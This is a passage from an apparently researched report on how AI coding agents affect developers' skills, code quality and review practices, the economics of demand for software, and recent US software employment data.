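How students used the agent mattered too. Those who pasted in the instructions and automatically accepted its edits understood the least. Osmani reports a similar result from an Anthropic experiment in which engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Engineers who had AI write the code scored 17% lower on a later quiz than those who worked without it, but those who used it to ask about concepts kept up.

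Two other studies suggest that the effect outlasts the task. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask AI for help. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and their results with AI made them look more capable than they were. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose work showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly, except for those on the rosters of two elite contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics. This study can't show that AI caused the slower progress, since people who were learning less may have turned to it more.

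These studies cover learners and short tasks, so they provide little evidence on whether a senior engineer's judgement declines over years of approving agents' work. The nearest evidence comes from medicine. Shaw and Nave cite research in which doctors who had used AI during endoscopies became worse at diagnosing without it.

### What developers keep and what they let through

The evidence from real projects is less gloomy. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. Narayanan and Kapoor took their figures on agent sessions from its first release, published in April. In the September release, which has more than three times as many sessions, developers keep 59% of the agents' code, up from 44%, and vibe-coded changes introduce 3.8 times as many vulnerabilities per line as human ones, down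 from nine times.

| Who wrote the committed code | Share of sessions | Vulnerabilities introduced per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 25% | 0.12 |
| People and an agent | 34% | 0.15 |
| An agent, more than 99% of it | 41% | 0.47 |

Code that people and agents wrote together was almost as safe as human code. A person who stays involved may catch most security problems, or people may hand whole programs to agents mainly for low-stakes work where nobody cares much about security. Baumann and colleagues counted vulnerabilities with a program that looks for known patterns, so they would have missed subtler faults in all three groups of code.

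Baumann and colleagues call the bottom row vibe coding, but they sorted sessions by who wrote the code and couldn't see who read it, so the row doesn't show what happens when nobody supervises an agent. An engineer at Stripe who carefully reviews an agent's pull request would fall into this group. Developers in the group corrected or rejected the agent's work after almost half of their prompts, about as often as everyone else. Agents rarely asked for their input, stopping to ask a question in only 3% of turns.

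The developers chose to share their logs, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company whose tool records them. Baumann and colleagues can't see sessions where the developer discarded all of the agent's work. The dataset probably overrepresents enthusiasts, and it doesn't cover private company code.

### A product whose engineer read almost none of its code

A professor of software engineering went further and deliberately stopped reading the code. *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) describes how he spent 12 weeks building a system that makes lecture slides and other documents accessible to people with disabilities. He set goals, chose the structure and decided when to release. Claude wrote 420,000 lines of product code, and he inspected almost none of it. People at several institutions used the system.

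He relied on a system that checked the agents' work. It included tests, code scanners, tools and documents for the agents, and came to 1.16 million lines, 2.75 times the size of the product. Agents wrote this too, and his main contribution was deciding what it should check.

He usually decided this after something had gone wrong. If a failure looked like a one-off, an agent fixed it. If it looked like the first of many, he changed the system to make failures of that kind visible or impossible. At the online shop, a script that rejects negative payments would make the failure visible, while storing amounts in a format that can't hold negative numbers would make it impossible.

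At first he had agents inspect whether other agents respected the boundaries between parts of the program. As the program grew, the inspections became expensive and their results varied. He therefore had the boundaries written in a form that ordinary programs could check, and those programs gradually replaced the inspecting agents.

The case shows that someone can direct a large program without reading it, at least for a few months. It shows less about quality. Davis and colleagues report that the professor converted about 100,000 lines of the website to another language in two days with no defects, but this counts only defects that his own checks found. Users found some that the checks had missed. Some documents passed the standard accessibility checkers but had lost part of their meaning. For example, a checker can confirm that a chart has a written description, but not that the description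 is right.

Few people are in the position of the professor, who is also one of the paper's authors. He had worked as a software engineer for five years and written around 100,000 lines of code before generative AI existed. He could also change any part of the system without asking permission, which most employees can't. Davis and colleagues report that the work led to obsessive use of the tools, physical strain and neglected relationships.

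AI may also learn to make judgements like the professor's. Claude didn't suggest such safeguards at first, but it began to propose plausible ones once the codebase contained enough examples.

### What tests, fuzzing and proofs miss

Some engineers conclude that nobody needs to read code. In *The last reader*, Ward (2026) says he no longer reads it. If something in the product looks wrong, he describes it and an agent fixes it. Other agents review changes against his team's written standards, and automated tests score the results. He thinks many complaints about AI-written code come from a standard of readability meant for human readers, and that this standard can be dropped once people stop reading code.

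He also doubts that reading code was ever much protection. In October, developers disclosed a group of flaws that had been in PHP, a language that runs much of the web, for more than a decade. A PHP developer had seen signs of one flaw in 2024, but the team couldn't agree on a fix and other work took priority. This year security researchers using AI models turned the flaws into working attacks. The case only partly supports Ward, because a person did notice something and the team failed to act.

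Nobody knows what share of faults human reviewers find in general. Several participants at the Thoughtworks retreat remarked that nobody present had any figures for it. Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray (2026), in *Skills for the future software profession*, report on two meetings of researchers and engineers who had noticed developers accepting AI-written code with little scrutiny. They expect checks that a machine can run to become the main reason to trust software.

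Those checks differ in what they can find. The table uses the shop's refund rule.

| Check | What it does | A fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Run the program on chosen examples and compare the results with the expected ones | A wrong refund for a kind of order nobody listed, such as one paid partly with a gift card |
| Property-based tests | Try many random inputs against a general rule, such as "never pay back more than the customer paid" | A refund that is too small |
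| Fuzzing | Feeds the program strange input to make it fail | A refund that runs smoothly and goes to the wrong card |
| Static analysis | Scans the code for known dangerous patterns without running it | Store credit for items that were never on sale |
| Mutation testing | Puts small faults into the code to see whether the tests notice | A step that the agent left out, since there is no code to alter |
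| Back-testing | Runs the new version on past orders and compares the results with the old ones | A problem with a kind of order the shop has never had |
| Proof | Shows mathematically that the code obeys its specification for every possible input | A specification that forgets the EU's 14-day rule |

A company that used all seven checks would catch many faults that a tired reviewer would miss, but somebody would still have to define the right result for each check. Roychoudhury and colleagues note that AI has made proofs much easier to find, so the hard part is now writing the right specification. They expect agents to draft specifications too, and engineers to judge whether a draft matches what people meant.

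Programmers have long answered for machine instructions that they never read, because they trust the compiler that produces them. But a compiler starts from code that states exactly what the program should do, whereas an AI agent starts from a few sentences and fills in the rest. Somebody has to find out how it filled the gaps, either by reading the code or by testing the program, for example by trying twenty awkward orders on a refund page.

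Design faults are harder to find from outside. The agent that recorded store credits as negative payments could pass all seven checks. Ward answers that agents make it easy to restructure code later, and the professor's two-day conversion suggests that he is often right. But this is less true of data, because by the time the shop discovered the problem, it would have two years of accounts in the wrong form, and perhaps tax returns based on them.

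So the person who answers for the software can probably stop reading most of it. She still needs to know which failures matter, which ones will recur and what nobody has thought to check. Roychoudhury and colleagues warn that a team can lose this knowledge while its software keeps working, a loss they call "cognitive debt". A team has it when nobody remembers why the software is designed as it is or which business rules must always hold. Claude Code's developers may already have some, since none of them has a complete mental model of the codebase.

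### Who will have the judgement in twenty years?

Some engineers who learned their trade before agents will still be working in 2046, when today's 35-year-olds will be 55. But there will be fewer of them each year, and it isn't clear that anyone is replacing them. According to *From Producing to Validating* (2026), spotting a plausible-looking bug can take more seniority than writing the code. If so, beginners who start by checking agents' code would be starting with the harder job.

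Yu and Moon (2026), in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, looked for the causes by interviewing 14 people in South Korea in March 2026, for about 50 minutes each. Six were engineers with at least six years' experience, and eight were students or recent graduates who had not yet started their careers. Yu and Moon grouped what people said into themes and looked for accounts that didn't fit.

They call their main finding "absorption". Senior engineers now use AI to do the small fixes, routine features and first attempts at debugging that they used to hand to juniors. One start-up founder said he had let many junior engineers go in late 2025 and seen no effect on productivity. He couldn't think of anything a junior did better than a Claude subscription costing 100,000 won (about $70) a month.

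The same founder had begun his career doing this kind of work, writing code to order and debugging every day as a part-time developer. He saw where the change was leading, and said "nobody has a solution" to the question of who would become the next senior engineers. Yu and Moon explain his behaviour by timing, since he saves money now and other people bear the consequences later.

Students described losing practice even earlier. One had tried to do assignments without AI until he saw that everyone else was getting nearly perfect marks. The same student's comparison of two courses shows why marks don't reveal the problem:

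- In a machine learning course, he worked through the material himself and felt he had learned a great deal.
- In a deep learning course, he got the same grade and felt he had mainly become better at using ChatGPT.

One senior engineer at a large company disagreed that juniors were losing out, saying that juniors there did much the same work and learned much the same things as before, now with AI to help. Yu and Moon suggest that large companies with formal training protect juniors better than start-ups do, but this is only a guess, since there is only one such account.

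The interviews give some evidence of how the loss might happen, but they covered only fourteen people from the researchers' own networks and can't show how common it is. The students hadn't yet had junior jobs, so they could describe only university. South Korea is also unusual, with very high use of AI at work and a sharp fall in hiring of new graduates.

The worry extends beyond Korea. Thoughtworks reports that participants in several sessions at its retreat independently raised the fear that if senior engineers work only with agents, juniors will lose the chance to develop good judgement through hands-on work. Participants thought senior engineers did well with agents because they already knew what good work looked like.

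### Paying for practice

Juniors used to cover the cost of their training by doing simple tasks. Suppose agents can now do those tasks, so a company spends $150,000 more on a junior over three years than his work is worth. After that, his judgement earns the company $60,000 a year more than his salary. The company breaks even if he stays another two and a half years. If he leaves after one, it has lost $90,000, and his next employer gets a trained engineer without paying for the training, so every company would rather have others do it.

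Most proposed remedies involve companies protecting some practice anyway. An interviewee in Yu and Moon's study said that newcomers to her team first make a tiny correction, such as adding a missing full stop, and take it through review to release. They then get larger tasks without instructions on how to solve them, and eventually have to find a problem worth fixing. Thoughtworks recommends that several engineers work on one task together and that teams set "learning checkpoints".

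Others would change the tools. *Agents That Teach* (2026) proposes agents that help developers learn as they work, and Balepur and colleagues suggest discouraging lazy prompts. These changes could help people who want to learn, but the students in Balepur's study preferred the agent because it was quick and easy, even though they said they understood less. Companies that sell agents also have little reason to make their products slower than their competitors'.

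Osmani makes a habit of deciding what he expects before reading an agent's answer and keeping changes small enough to understand, and he recommends writing some code without AI every week. Similarly, in 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to give their pilots chances to fly by hand, so that automation wouldn't erode their skills. Nuclear plant operators in the United States must practise emergencies in simulators to keep their licences, and that rule works because plants can't opt out. Most software companies have no such regulator, and an engineer who spends Friday afternoons coding by hand may look slow beside colleagues who don't.

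Tests without AI would at least show who had learned something. The contests in the Codeforces study appear to do this, since they ban AI and seem to select people who use AI to supplement their practice rather than replace it. Employers could test applicants the same way to find out who can already judge code, but the tests wouldn't teach that skill to the others.

Universities could change what they teach. Roychoudhury and colleagues want students to learn to judge specifications, direct groups of agents and understand a field such as finance or health care. Yu and Moon would require courses in which AI can't do the learning for the student.

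Agents might also help engineers develop judgement faster. Davis and colleagues describe related failures that would normally have been far apart but appeared within days of one another, which helped the professor see their common cause. A junior engineer who worked this way for two years might meet more failures than her boss did in ten, but she would learn from them only if somebody made her work out the cause of each before the agent fixed it.

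## Does more software mean more work for people?

Training new engineers is worthwhile only if companies will need them. Agents are making software cheaper, so people will probably buy more of it. Engineers will have more work only if purchases grow faster than the engineering hours needed for each purchase fall.

### The condition for more hours

Suppose engineers become k times as productive and competition brings the price of software down in step, to 1/k of what it was. How much more people then buy depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. If e is the same at every price, purchases grow to k^e times their old level. Each purchase takes 1/k of the hours it used to, so total hours become this many times what they were:

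k^e × 1/k = k^(e − 1)

If engineers become three times as productive, the results are:

| Elasticity (e) | Software bought | Engineers' hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times as much | 0.6 times as many |
| 1 | 3 times | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 5.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 2 | 9 times | 3 times |

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives the same rule, that higher productivity adds jobs in an industry if e is above 1 and removes them if e is below 1. The k in the formula is the gain in finished software, which is smaller than the gain in coding because, as Chen and Stratton found, much of the extra code gets held up in review.

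If wages are the only cost, everything customers spend on software pays for engineers' hours, so hours rise only if total spending rises. An endless appetite for software, which Voss assumes in *We are all Product Engineers now*, doesn't guarantee that. If the price elasticity of demand (e) is 0.5, purchases grow without limit as the price approaches zero, but every tenfold price cut reduces engineers' hours by about two-thirds.

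The online shop's list of possible improvements is a small example of this. When agents cut the price of an improvement to an eighth, the owner ordered four instead of one, and the engineer's work fell from four weeks to two, so e was about 0.7. If four local businesses that had never hired an engineer each ordered one improvement at the new price, e for the whole group would be 1, and the engineer would again have four weeks' work.

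Growth at a single company, by contrast, can overstate the overall gain in work. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied hiring at firms that adopted GitHub's AI coding assistant. They warn that these firms may grow by taking customers from competitors, in which case their extra work is work their competitors lose.

### Jevons's paradox

Optimists often cite Jevons's paradox as a reason to expect more engineers. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI use, recounts William Stanley Jevons's 19th-century argument that more efficient steam engines made power from coal cheaper and so led people to use more coal. In the software version, an engineer's hour takes the place of a ton of coal. An engine that needs a third of the coal for the same work raises total coal use only if e for steam power is above 1. Jevons's paradox is therefore one possible result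 of the formula, and it doesn't show which result to expect for software.

*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) predicts that lower development costs will make programs worthwhile for individual, temporary or one-off needs, but it describes the size of the overall expansion in software as an open empirical question.

Schmidt (2026), in *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, expects more software and fewer developers, for three reasons:

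- Companies are short of ideas, so extra developers wouldn't produce much more good software.
- Efficiency is growing faster than demand, and one freelancer now does the work of several.
- Much of the new software comes from restaurant owners, coaches and teachers who never employed developers and never will.

His first reason, if true, would make e low. The second depends on e being low, because if e were above 1, greater efficiency would mean more hours for developers. The third could hold even if e is high, because the people spending many more hours making software would not be engineers.

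### How elastic is demand for software?

Narayanan and Kapoor think demand for software is highly elastic. They point out that the number of programmers in the United States grew from almost none around 1950 to millions today, and that a modern car runs about a hundred million lines of code. But computers also became far cheaper over those years, which would have raised demand for software even if its own price had stayed the same.

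Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, puts the growth of US software output, adjusted for price changes, at about 9.3% a year. Output per developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. If prices fell exactly in step with productivity and nothing else affected purchases, e, the price elasticity of demand for software, would be roughly between 1.5 and 2.3.

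That range is probably too high, because other things also affected purchases, such as rising incomes and billions of people buying smartphones. If such changes caused 4 of the 9.3 percentage points, e would be about 0.9 at the recent rate of productivity growth, and engineers' hours would shrink as productivity rose. A better estimate would need price changes unrelated to demand, and nobody seems to have published such an estimate for software as a whole.

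The elasticity can also change over time. In his earlier paper, Bessen made rough estimates of it for three industries, early and late in their history:

| Product | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen's explanation is that people value some uses of a product more than others. Someone might pay a high price for a first set of clothes but buy curtains only when cloth is cheap. A price cut therefore opens up many new uses while cloth is expensive, but few once people have most of the cloth they want. During the 19th century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold and people's consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more than three times as much labour. Later, the same kind of progress removed jobs.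 American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth had over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Bessen attributes most of such losses to technology and changing demand, and some to trade.

Cotton took well over a century to go through both stages. Bessen thought elasticities would change slowly enough for his analysis to hold for ten or twenty years, but agents could cut the price of software much faster than looms cut the price of cloth. Demand for some kinds of software may already be nearly met, since people's total use of new apps stayed flat while the number of apps grew. But software for running a warehouse or checking invoices doesn't compete for anyone's spare time, and programmers keep finding new uses for software, which could keep e above 1 for longer than in textiles.

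### When agents do most of the work

The formula above assumes that engineers' wages are the whole cost of software. Once agents do much of the work, part of the cost is computing power, and human hours can fall much further than the price.

If the cost of a piece of software falls to 20% of its old level, and that cost is split evenly between engineers and computing, each piece takes 10% of the engineering hours it used to. With a price elasticity of demand (e) of 1.5, people buy 0.2^(−1.5), or about 11.2, times as much software, so total hours rise by about 12% (11.2 × 0.10 = 1.12). If each piece needed only 1% of the old hours at the same 20% cost, total hours would fall by about 89%.

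| Cost per piece | Human hours per piece | Software bought (e = 1.5) | Total human hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the old level | 20% | 11.2 times as much | 2.2 times as many |
| 20% | 10% | 11.2 times | 1.12 times |
| 20% | 1% | 11.2 times | 0.11 times |
| 2% | 1% | 354 times | 3.5 times |

If software costs 20% of what it used to, total hours rise only if each piece still takes more than about 9% of the old hours. In general, if the cost falls to a share c of its old level, total hours rise only if the hours per piece stay above a share c^e of their old level, where e is the elasticity of demand (about 1.5 in this example).

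Comparing the last two rows shows that cheap computing helps engineers as long as every piece of software still needs some of their time. But the last row depends on e staying at 1.5 while the price falls fiftyfold, which is doubtful given the history of cotton, steel and cars.

Companies partly choose how many hours of human work go into each piece of software. A company that stops reading every change and samples one in twenty cuts its review hours by 95%, even if its AI agents haven't improved. If the human hours per piece reach zero, the elasticity of demand no longer matters because, as Bessen writes, demand for a product doesn't affect employment in an occupation once machines have completely replaced the people in it.

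### New tasks and who does them

Even if demand for today's software work shrinks, people could find work in tasks that don't exist yet. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) describe two opposing effects. Automation takes tasks away from people (displacement), while new tasks in which people have a comparative advantage give them work again (reinstatement). They found that over the three decades before their paper, displacement had accelerated, especially in manufacturing, and reinstatement had weakened.

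In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) measured how much new work has appeared. To find new job titles, they compared successive editions of the US Census Bureau's index of the titles people write on their forms. "Technician, fingernail" appeared in 2000 and "Solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. They estimate that most American workers today are in specialties introduced after 1940.

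They then compared the text of a century of US patents with descriptions of occupations. They counted a patent as augmenting an occupation if it resembled what the occupation produces, and as automating the occupation's tasks if it resembled the tasks its workers perform. For example, a patented method of strengthening fingernails augmented the work of nail technicians, while a patent for a wash-and-wear coat automated the work of laundry workers.

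New job titles appeared where augmenting inventions were common, while automating inventions brought no new titles and reduced employment. To test whether the inventions caused these changes, the economists used breakthroughs from two decades earlier to predict later patents, and found the same pattern. They also found signs that automation had become more damaging to jobs over the past four decades, while augmentation had not become more helpful.

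New work also tends to pay well. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the scarce expertise it requires. According to MIT, the wage premium is four times larger for new work that comes from technological change than for other new work.

A coding agent both augments and automates an engineer's job, since it improves what she can deliver and does many of the tasks she used to do. Unlike most of the inventions in the patent data, an agent, or its successor a year later, may also be able to do the new tasks that automation creates. The power loom took over weaving but couldn't repair looms, so that new job went to people. Autor and colleagues say that automation may well create new tasks for machines, but they couldn't measure those.

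A new task becomes a job only if people do it better or more cheaply than agents. Suppose an online shop needs someone to mark fifty refund conversations every morning. If a person charges $60 for this and an agent does it equally well for $1, the task doesn't create a job. Harness engineering, product engineering and the other proposed kinds of work all have to meet this condition, and they may have to meet it again after each new model.

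*AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* points out that so far people have gained overall, because production has still depended on some tasks that machines couldn't do. The work that grew included content moderation, driving for ride-hailing apps and preparing food. If that pattern continues, a former engineer might easily find work, but not in software.

### Scarce computing power

Some economists think people could still have work even if AI agents become better than them at every task, including new ones. They base this on comparative advantage, the principle that producers gain by specialising in the work that requires them to give up the least other work. In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith gives the example of Marc, who is better than his secretary at everything, including secretarial work. Marc still employs a secretary because his time is limited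 and worth more elsewhere. For AI, the equivalent limit is probably computing power, according to the original 2024 article as quoted in *Plentiful, High Paying Jobs in the Age of AI*. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* likewise argues that people are limited by time and AI by computing power, and that this difference is enough to keep people employed.

Suppose an agent can mark 20 refund conversations in an hour and a person can mark five. If the same hour of computing could earn $500 designing drugs, using it to mark conversations costs $25 for each one. A person could therefore charge up to $25 per conversation, or $125 an hour, and still get the work.

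The figure depends on how scarce computing is. If companies build so many data centres that another hour of computing earns only $10, having an agent mark a conversation costs 50 cents. The person can then earn at most $2.50 an hour, even though her comparative advantage hasn't changed. In general, her hourly pay can't exceed the price of an hour of computing multiplied by her output relative to the agent's, which here is a quarter. Her maximum pay therefore falls as agents improve or as added capacity makes computing cheaper.

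Critics of the argument focus on this weakness. *Why I'm worried about job loss* notes that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few remaining tasks at a fraction of today's wages. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to the 2024 article, Steve Newman writes that the principle relies on simplifying assumptions that fail when AI is strong enough. Smith claims only that plentiful, well-paid work is possible however good AI gets, and he objects to readers who took this as a promise.

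The comparative advantage argument is even less reassuring for engineers than for workers in general. It implies that computing power goes to the work where it earns most compared with people, which may include software. People would then have a comparative advantage in other work, perhaps childcare or roof repair.

### Compilers and programming in English

Programmers have already lived through large increases in productivity. Besides compilers, Erdil and colleagues mention libraries of ready-made code. In 2000, a web developer had to write a lot of code by hand to make a page that kept loading new items as the reader scrolled. By 2025, this took only a few lines that called an existing library. Employment of software engineers grew over those 25 years.

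This is good evidence that demand for software was elastic, at least over the price cuts that compilers and libraries brought. Agents resemble these tools in taking over routine detail and making more projects affordable. But programmers who no longer wrote machine code could move on to designing and testing programs, which compilers and libraries didn't do for them, and agents are improving at both.

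The number of programmers grew despite several earlier technologies that were expected to make them unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor mention FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, three computer languages which raised hopes that people without training would write their own programs. *Software Engineering is dead (again)* notes that COBOL read like English so that managers could use it, and that tools of the 1980s and 1990s were supposed to generate programs from business users' descriptions.

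Narayanan and Kapoor take this as further evidence that writing code was never the hard part. *Software Engineering is dead (again)* makes the same point with an anecdote about asking a colleague to put a case study on the web. The request seemed clear, but the colleague published the email itself as a file to download. The blog also notes that Western companies could have hired much cheaper developers abroad since the 1990s, and would have moved nearly all the work there if producing code had been the hard part. They didn't, because explaining what they wanted and settling unusual cases as they came up often cost more than the lower wages saved.

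These precedents are relevant to AI agents because the shop's owner will probably still make vague requests, but the precedents are weaker evidence about who will work out the details. A manager using COBOL had to state every step correctly or the program failed. An agent accepts a loose request, looks for the missing details, asks questions if instructed to, and shows the result. That is part of what engineers did for managers who gave up on COBOL. Narayanan and Kapoor would bet against people in other jobs taking over software production. But most users of the app builder Lovable aren't developers, so some of the old hope has already come true for small programs.

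### Farms and elevators

In agriculture, rising productivity eliminated most jobs. Farming employed 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2% today, according to Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that farming differs from software because people can eat only so many calories however cheap food becomes, so e is close to zero, whereas the amount of software in the world has grown a millionfold.

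The contrast is fair for the past, when most possible software didn't exist. It is less certain for the future, because in 1850 textiles also looked nothing like food. An occupation can also survive without keeping most of its workers. There are still farmers, and each produces far more than a farmer did in 1900, but most farming families have left the land since then.

The same caution applies to the more comforting fact that elevator operators are the only 1950 census occupation that automation eliminated. Bessen found that some other occupations had disappeared by 2010 because people stopped wanting the service, as with boardinghouse keepers, or because a different technology replaced it, as with telegraph operators. In nearly all the remaining occupations, machines took over only part of the job.

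Elevator operators were unusually easy to replace because their job had so few tasks. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* argues that the number of tasks in a job matters for two reasons. A person with 20 tasks still has 19 after a machine takes over one, and a company has much more reason to automate a job's last task, since only then can it stop paying the wage. According to the essay, truck drivers are therefore more of a concern than management consultants.

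Engineers are more like the consultants. In a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, which the essay explains, a worker's output is the product of the quality of all her tasks, and quality rises with the time she spends on each. Suppose she divides 40 hours equally among five tasks and agents then take over four. She can spend all 40 hours on the fifth, so her output rises even if the agents do each of the other four up to a third worse than she did. This makes her more valuable, but the company could now save her whole salary by automating her last task, whereas it had little to gain from automating any single task when she did all five.

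### The forecast about radiologists

Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists is probably the best-known failed forecast of this kind. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* counts more than 870 FDA-approved radiology AI tools and says they leave doctors more time for complex cases, patients and clinical judgement. Reading scans is one of several tasks in a radiologist's job, much as coding is in an engineer's.

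The approval count also suggests a difference between radiology and software. Each radiology tool usually looks for a few conditions in one kind of image, so a hospital needs many of them and still needs somebody to put the findings together. A single coding agent can take a change from request to pull request, and software companies can adopt one without asking a regulator. Radiologists have faced neither of these pressures, so their experience is a better guide to the prospects of engineers who write software for hospitals than of those who write it for shops.

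## What has happened to software jobs so far

Employment records show that the number of software developers in the United States has kept rising since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, though more slowly than before, and that young people have found it harder to get a first job.

### Developers and programmers in the official counts

US employers had about 1.69 million software developers and another 92,000 computer programmers in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). These counts exclude the self-employed. DeLong's 2025 figures are higher, at 2.25 million and 250,000, probably because they come from a survey in which people describe their own jobs.

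| Occupation | Jobs, May 2025 | Average yearly pay | Projected change in jobs, 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,687,890 | $148,100 | +10% |
| Software testers and quality assurance analysts | 186,740 | $111,490 | +6% |
| Computer programmers | 92,230 | $105,170 | −7% |
| Web developers | 70,190 | $98,770 | +4% |

The projections for developers and testers come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. The other two come from Wagedex's *Software Developers*, which republishes the bureau's data.

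Employers had 109,870 programmers in May 2024, according to Salary by Occupation's *Computer and Mathematical Occupations*, and by May 2025 the number had fallen by 16%. Over the same year, the number of testers fell by 7% and the number of web developers by 11%. These changes are approximate because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics combines three years of surveys for each estimate, so the May 2025 figures rest partly on answers from as early as November 2022.

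Some of the fall in programmers may be a change of job title, because the official line between programmers and developers is blurry. The bureau says developers design software and usually leave the coding to programmers, but there are 18 developers for every programmer, so that arrangement is unlikely to be common. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, looked at how people recorded as developers describe their duties and concluded that they are hands-on coders. The fall therefore doesn't necessarily mean that AI is eliminating the people who only write code and sparing those who also design.

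The number of developers is still growing. The base-year figures in the bureau's projections, which use a slightly broader count, rose from about 1.69 million developers in 2024 to 1.72 million in 2025, an increase of between 1% and 2%. Lemire (2026) points out in *The data does not show mass unemployment* that developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021. That period includes both a hiring boom and the slowdown that followed, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether the share is now rising or falling.

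The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) has lowered its growth projection for software developers. In July, it was still projecting 15.8% growth for 2024–34, or 267,700 more developers. Its August projection for 2025–35 is 10%, or 174,700 more. The bureau expects all occupations together to grow by only 3%.

### Job adverts at home and abroad

Job adverts fell much further than employment. *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026) reports that software postings on the job site Indeed peaked in early 2022. They fell by more than half during 2022 and 2023, according to Crane and Soto, and stayed roughly flat from 2024 before rising slightly. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported in October that US listings had risen 15%, led by senior and AI-related jobs, while employment of young developers had fallen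 20%.

Much of the evidence from other countries also comes from adverts, which show what employers want rather than how many people they employ. In Britain, employers now post four times as many adverts for senior programming jobs as for junior ones, according to *A narrowing pipeline?* by NFER, an education research foundation. In South Korea, IT adverts fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024, and only 4.4% were for entry-level jobs, Yu and Moon report. The Bank of Korea argues that employers there adjust by hiring fewer newcomers because wages are hard to cut.

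Denmark has better data because researchers can link surveys of AI use to official employment records. Humlum and Vestergaard did this in 2025 and found little effect of generative AI on pay or employment, according to Crane and Soto's summary. The Danish study came too early to capture much use of coding agents.

### Growth that fell from five per cent to one

Employment can keep growing and still be lower than it would have been without AI. Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve, tried to measure the difference. They used a monthly survey of households to track employment in the ten occupations in which programming matters most, from software developers to statistical assistants. About 5.7 million Americans worked in these occupations when ChatGPT appeared. Their number had been growing by about 4.9% a year, but growth then slowed to about 1% a year.

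Some of that slowdown came from trouble in the technology industry, which would have hurt accountants and receptionists there too. To exclude this effect, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would have been if coders' share of jobs within each industry had stayed constant. Suppose software publishers employ 1,000 people, including 360 coders, and then grow to 1,100 people. At a constant share, they would have 396 coders. If they have only 370, the 26 missing jobs count towards the estimated slowdown specific to coders.

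After this adjustment, coder employment has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release than before it, a difference of roughly 500,000 jobs over three years. Crane and Soto don't conclude that AI has removed that many jobs from the economy. Many would-be coders found other work, sometimes in jobs such as management that may now use their coding skills. Companies may also have held back on hiring because they expected AI to replace coders, even though it couldn't yet. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the method misses people who went to work for themselves.

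The estimate holds up when Crane and Soto leave out the pandemic months, the industry that does most contract software work, or software developers. They found no consistent slowdown among workers in the jobs least exposed to AI, and no break in coders' pay.

Other checks are less reassuring. When Crane and Soto made the group of coding occupations a quarter larger or smaller, about half of the results lost statistical significance. Coders had also been losing about one point a year relative to the constant-share benchmark before ChatGPT was released. A statistical test for when the trend changed gave June 2022, five months before the release, although the gap visibly widened only in mid-2024. Crane and Soto suspect that the test picked up the end of the pandemic rather than the arrival of ChatGPT.

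### A gap among workers aged 22 to 25

The best-known study of AI and employment, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), examines employment by age, using records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest US payroll company. It ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could help with or do, and compares people of the same age in more and less exposed occupations.

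*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (August 2026) extends an earlier analysis from July 2025 to June 2026. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers, up from 15% in the earlier analysis. It found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no sign that AI was displacing workers across the economy.

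The 19% is a fall relative to other occupations. Since November 2022, employment of this age group has fallen by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grown by about 10% in the others. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives about 0.81, a relative fall of 19%. The figure also covers many jobs outside software, such as customer service. For software developers alone, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* shows large falls in employment among those aged 22 to 25, modest falls in the next-youngest groups and growth among older developers.

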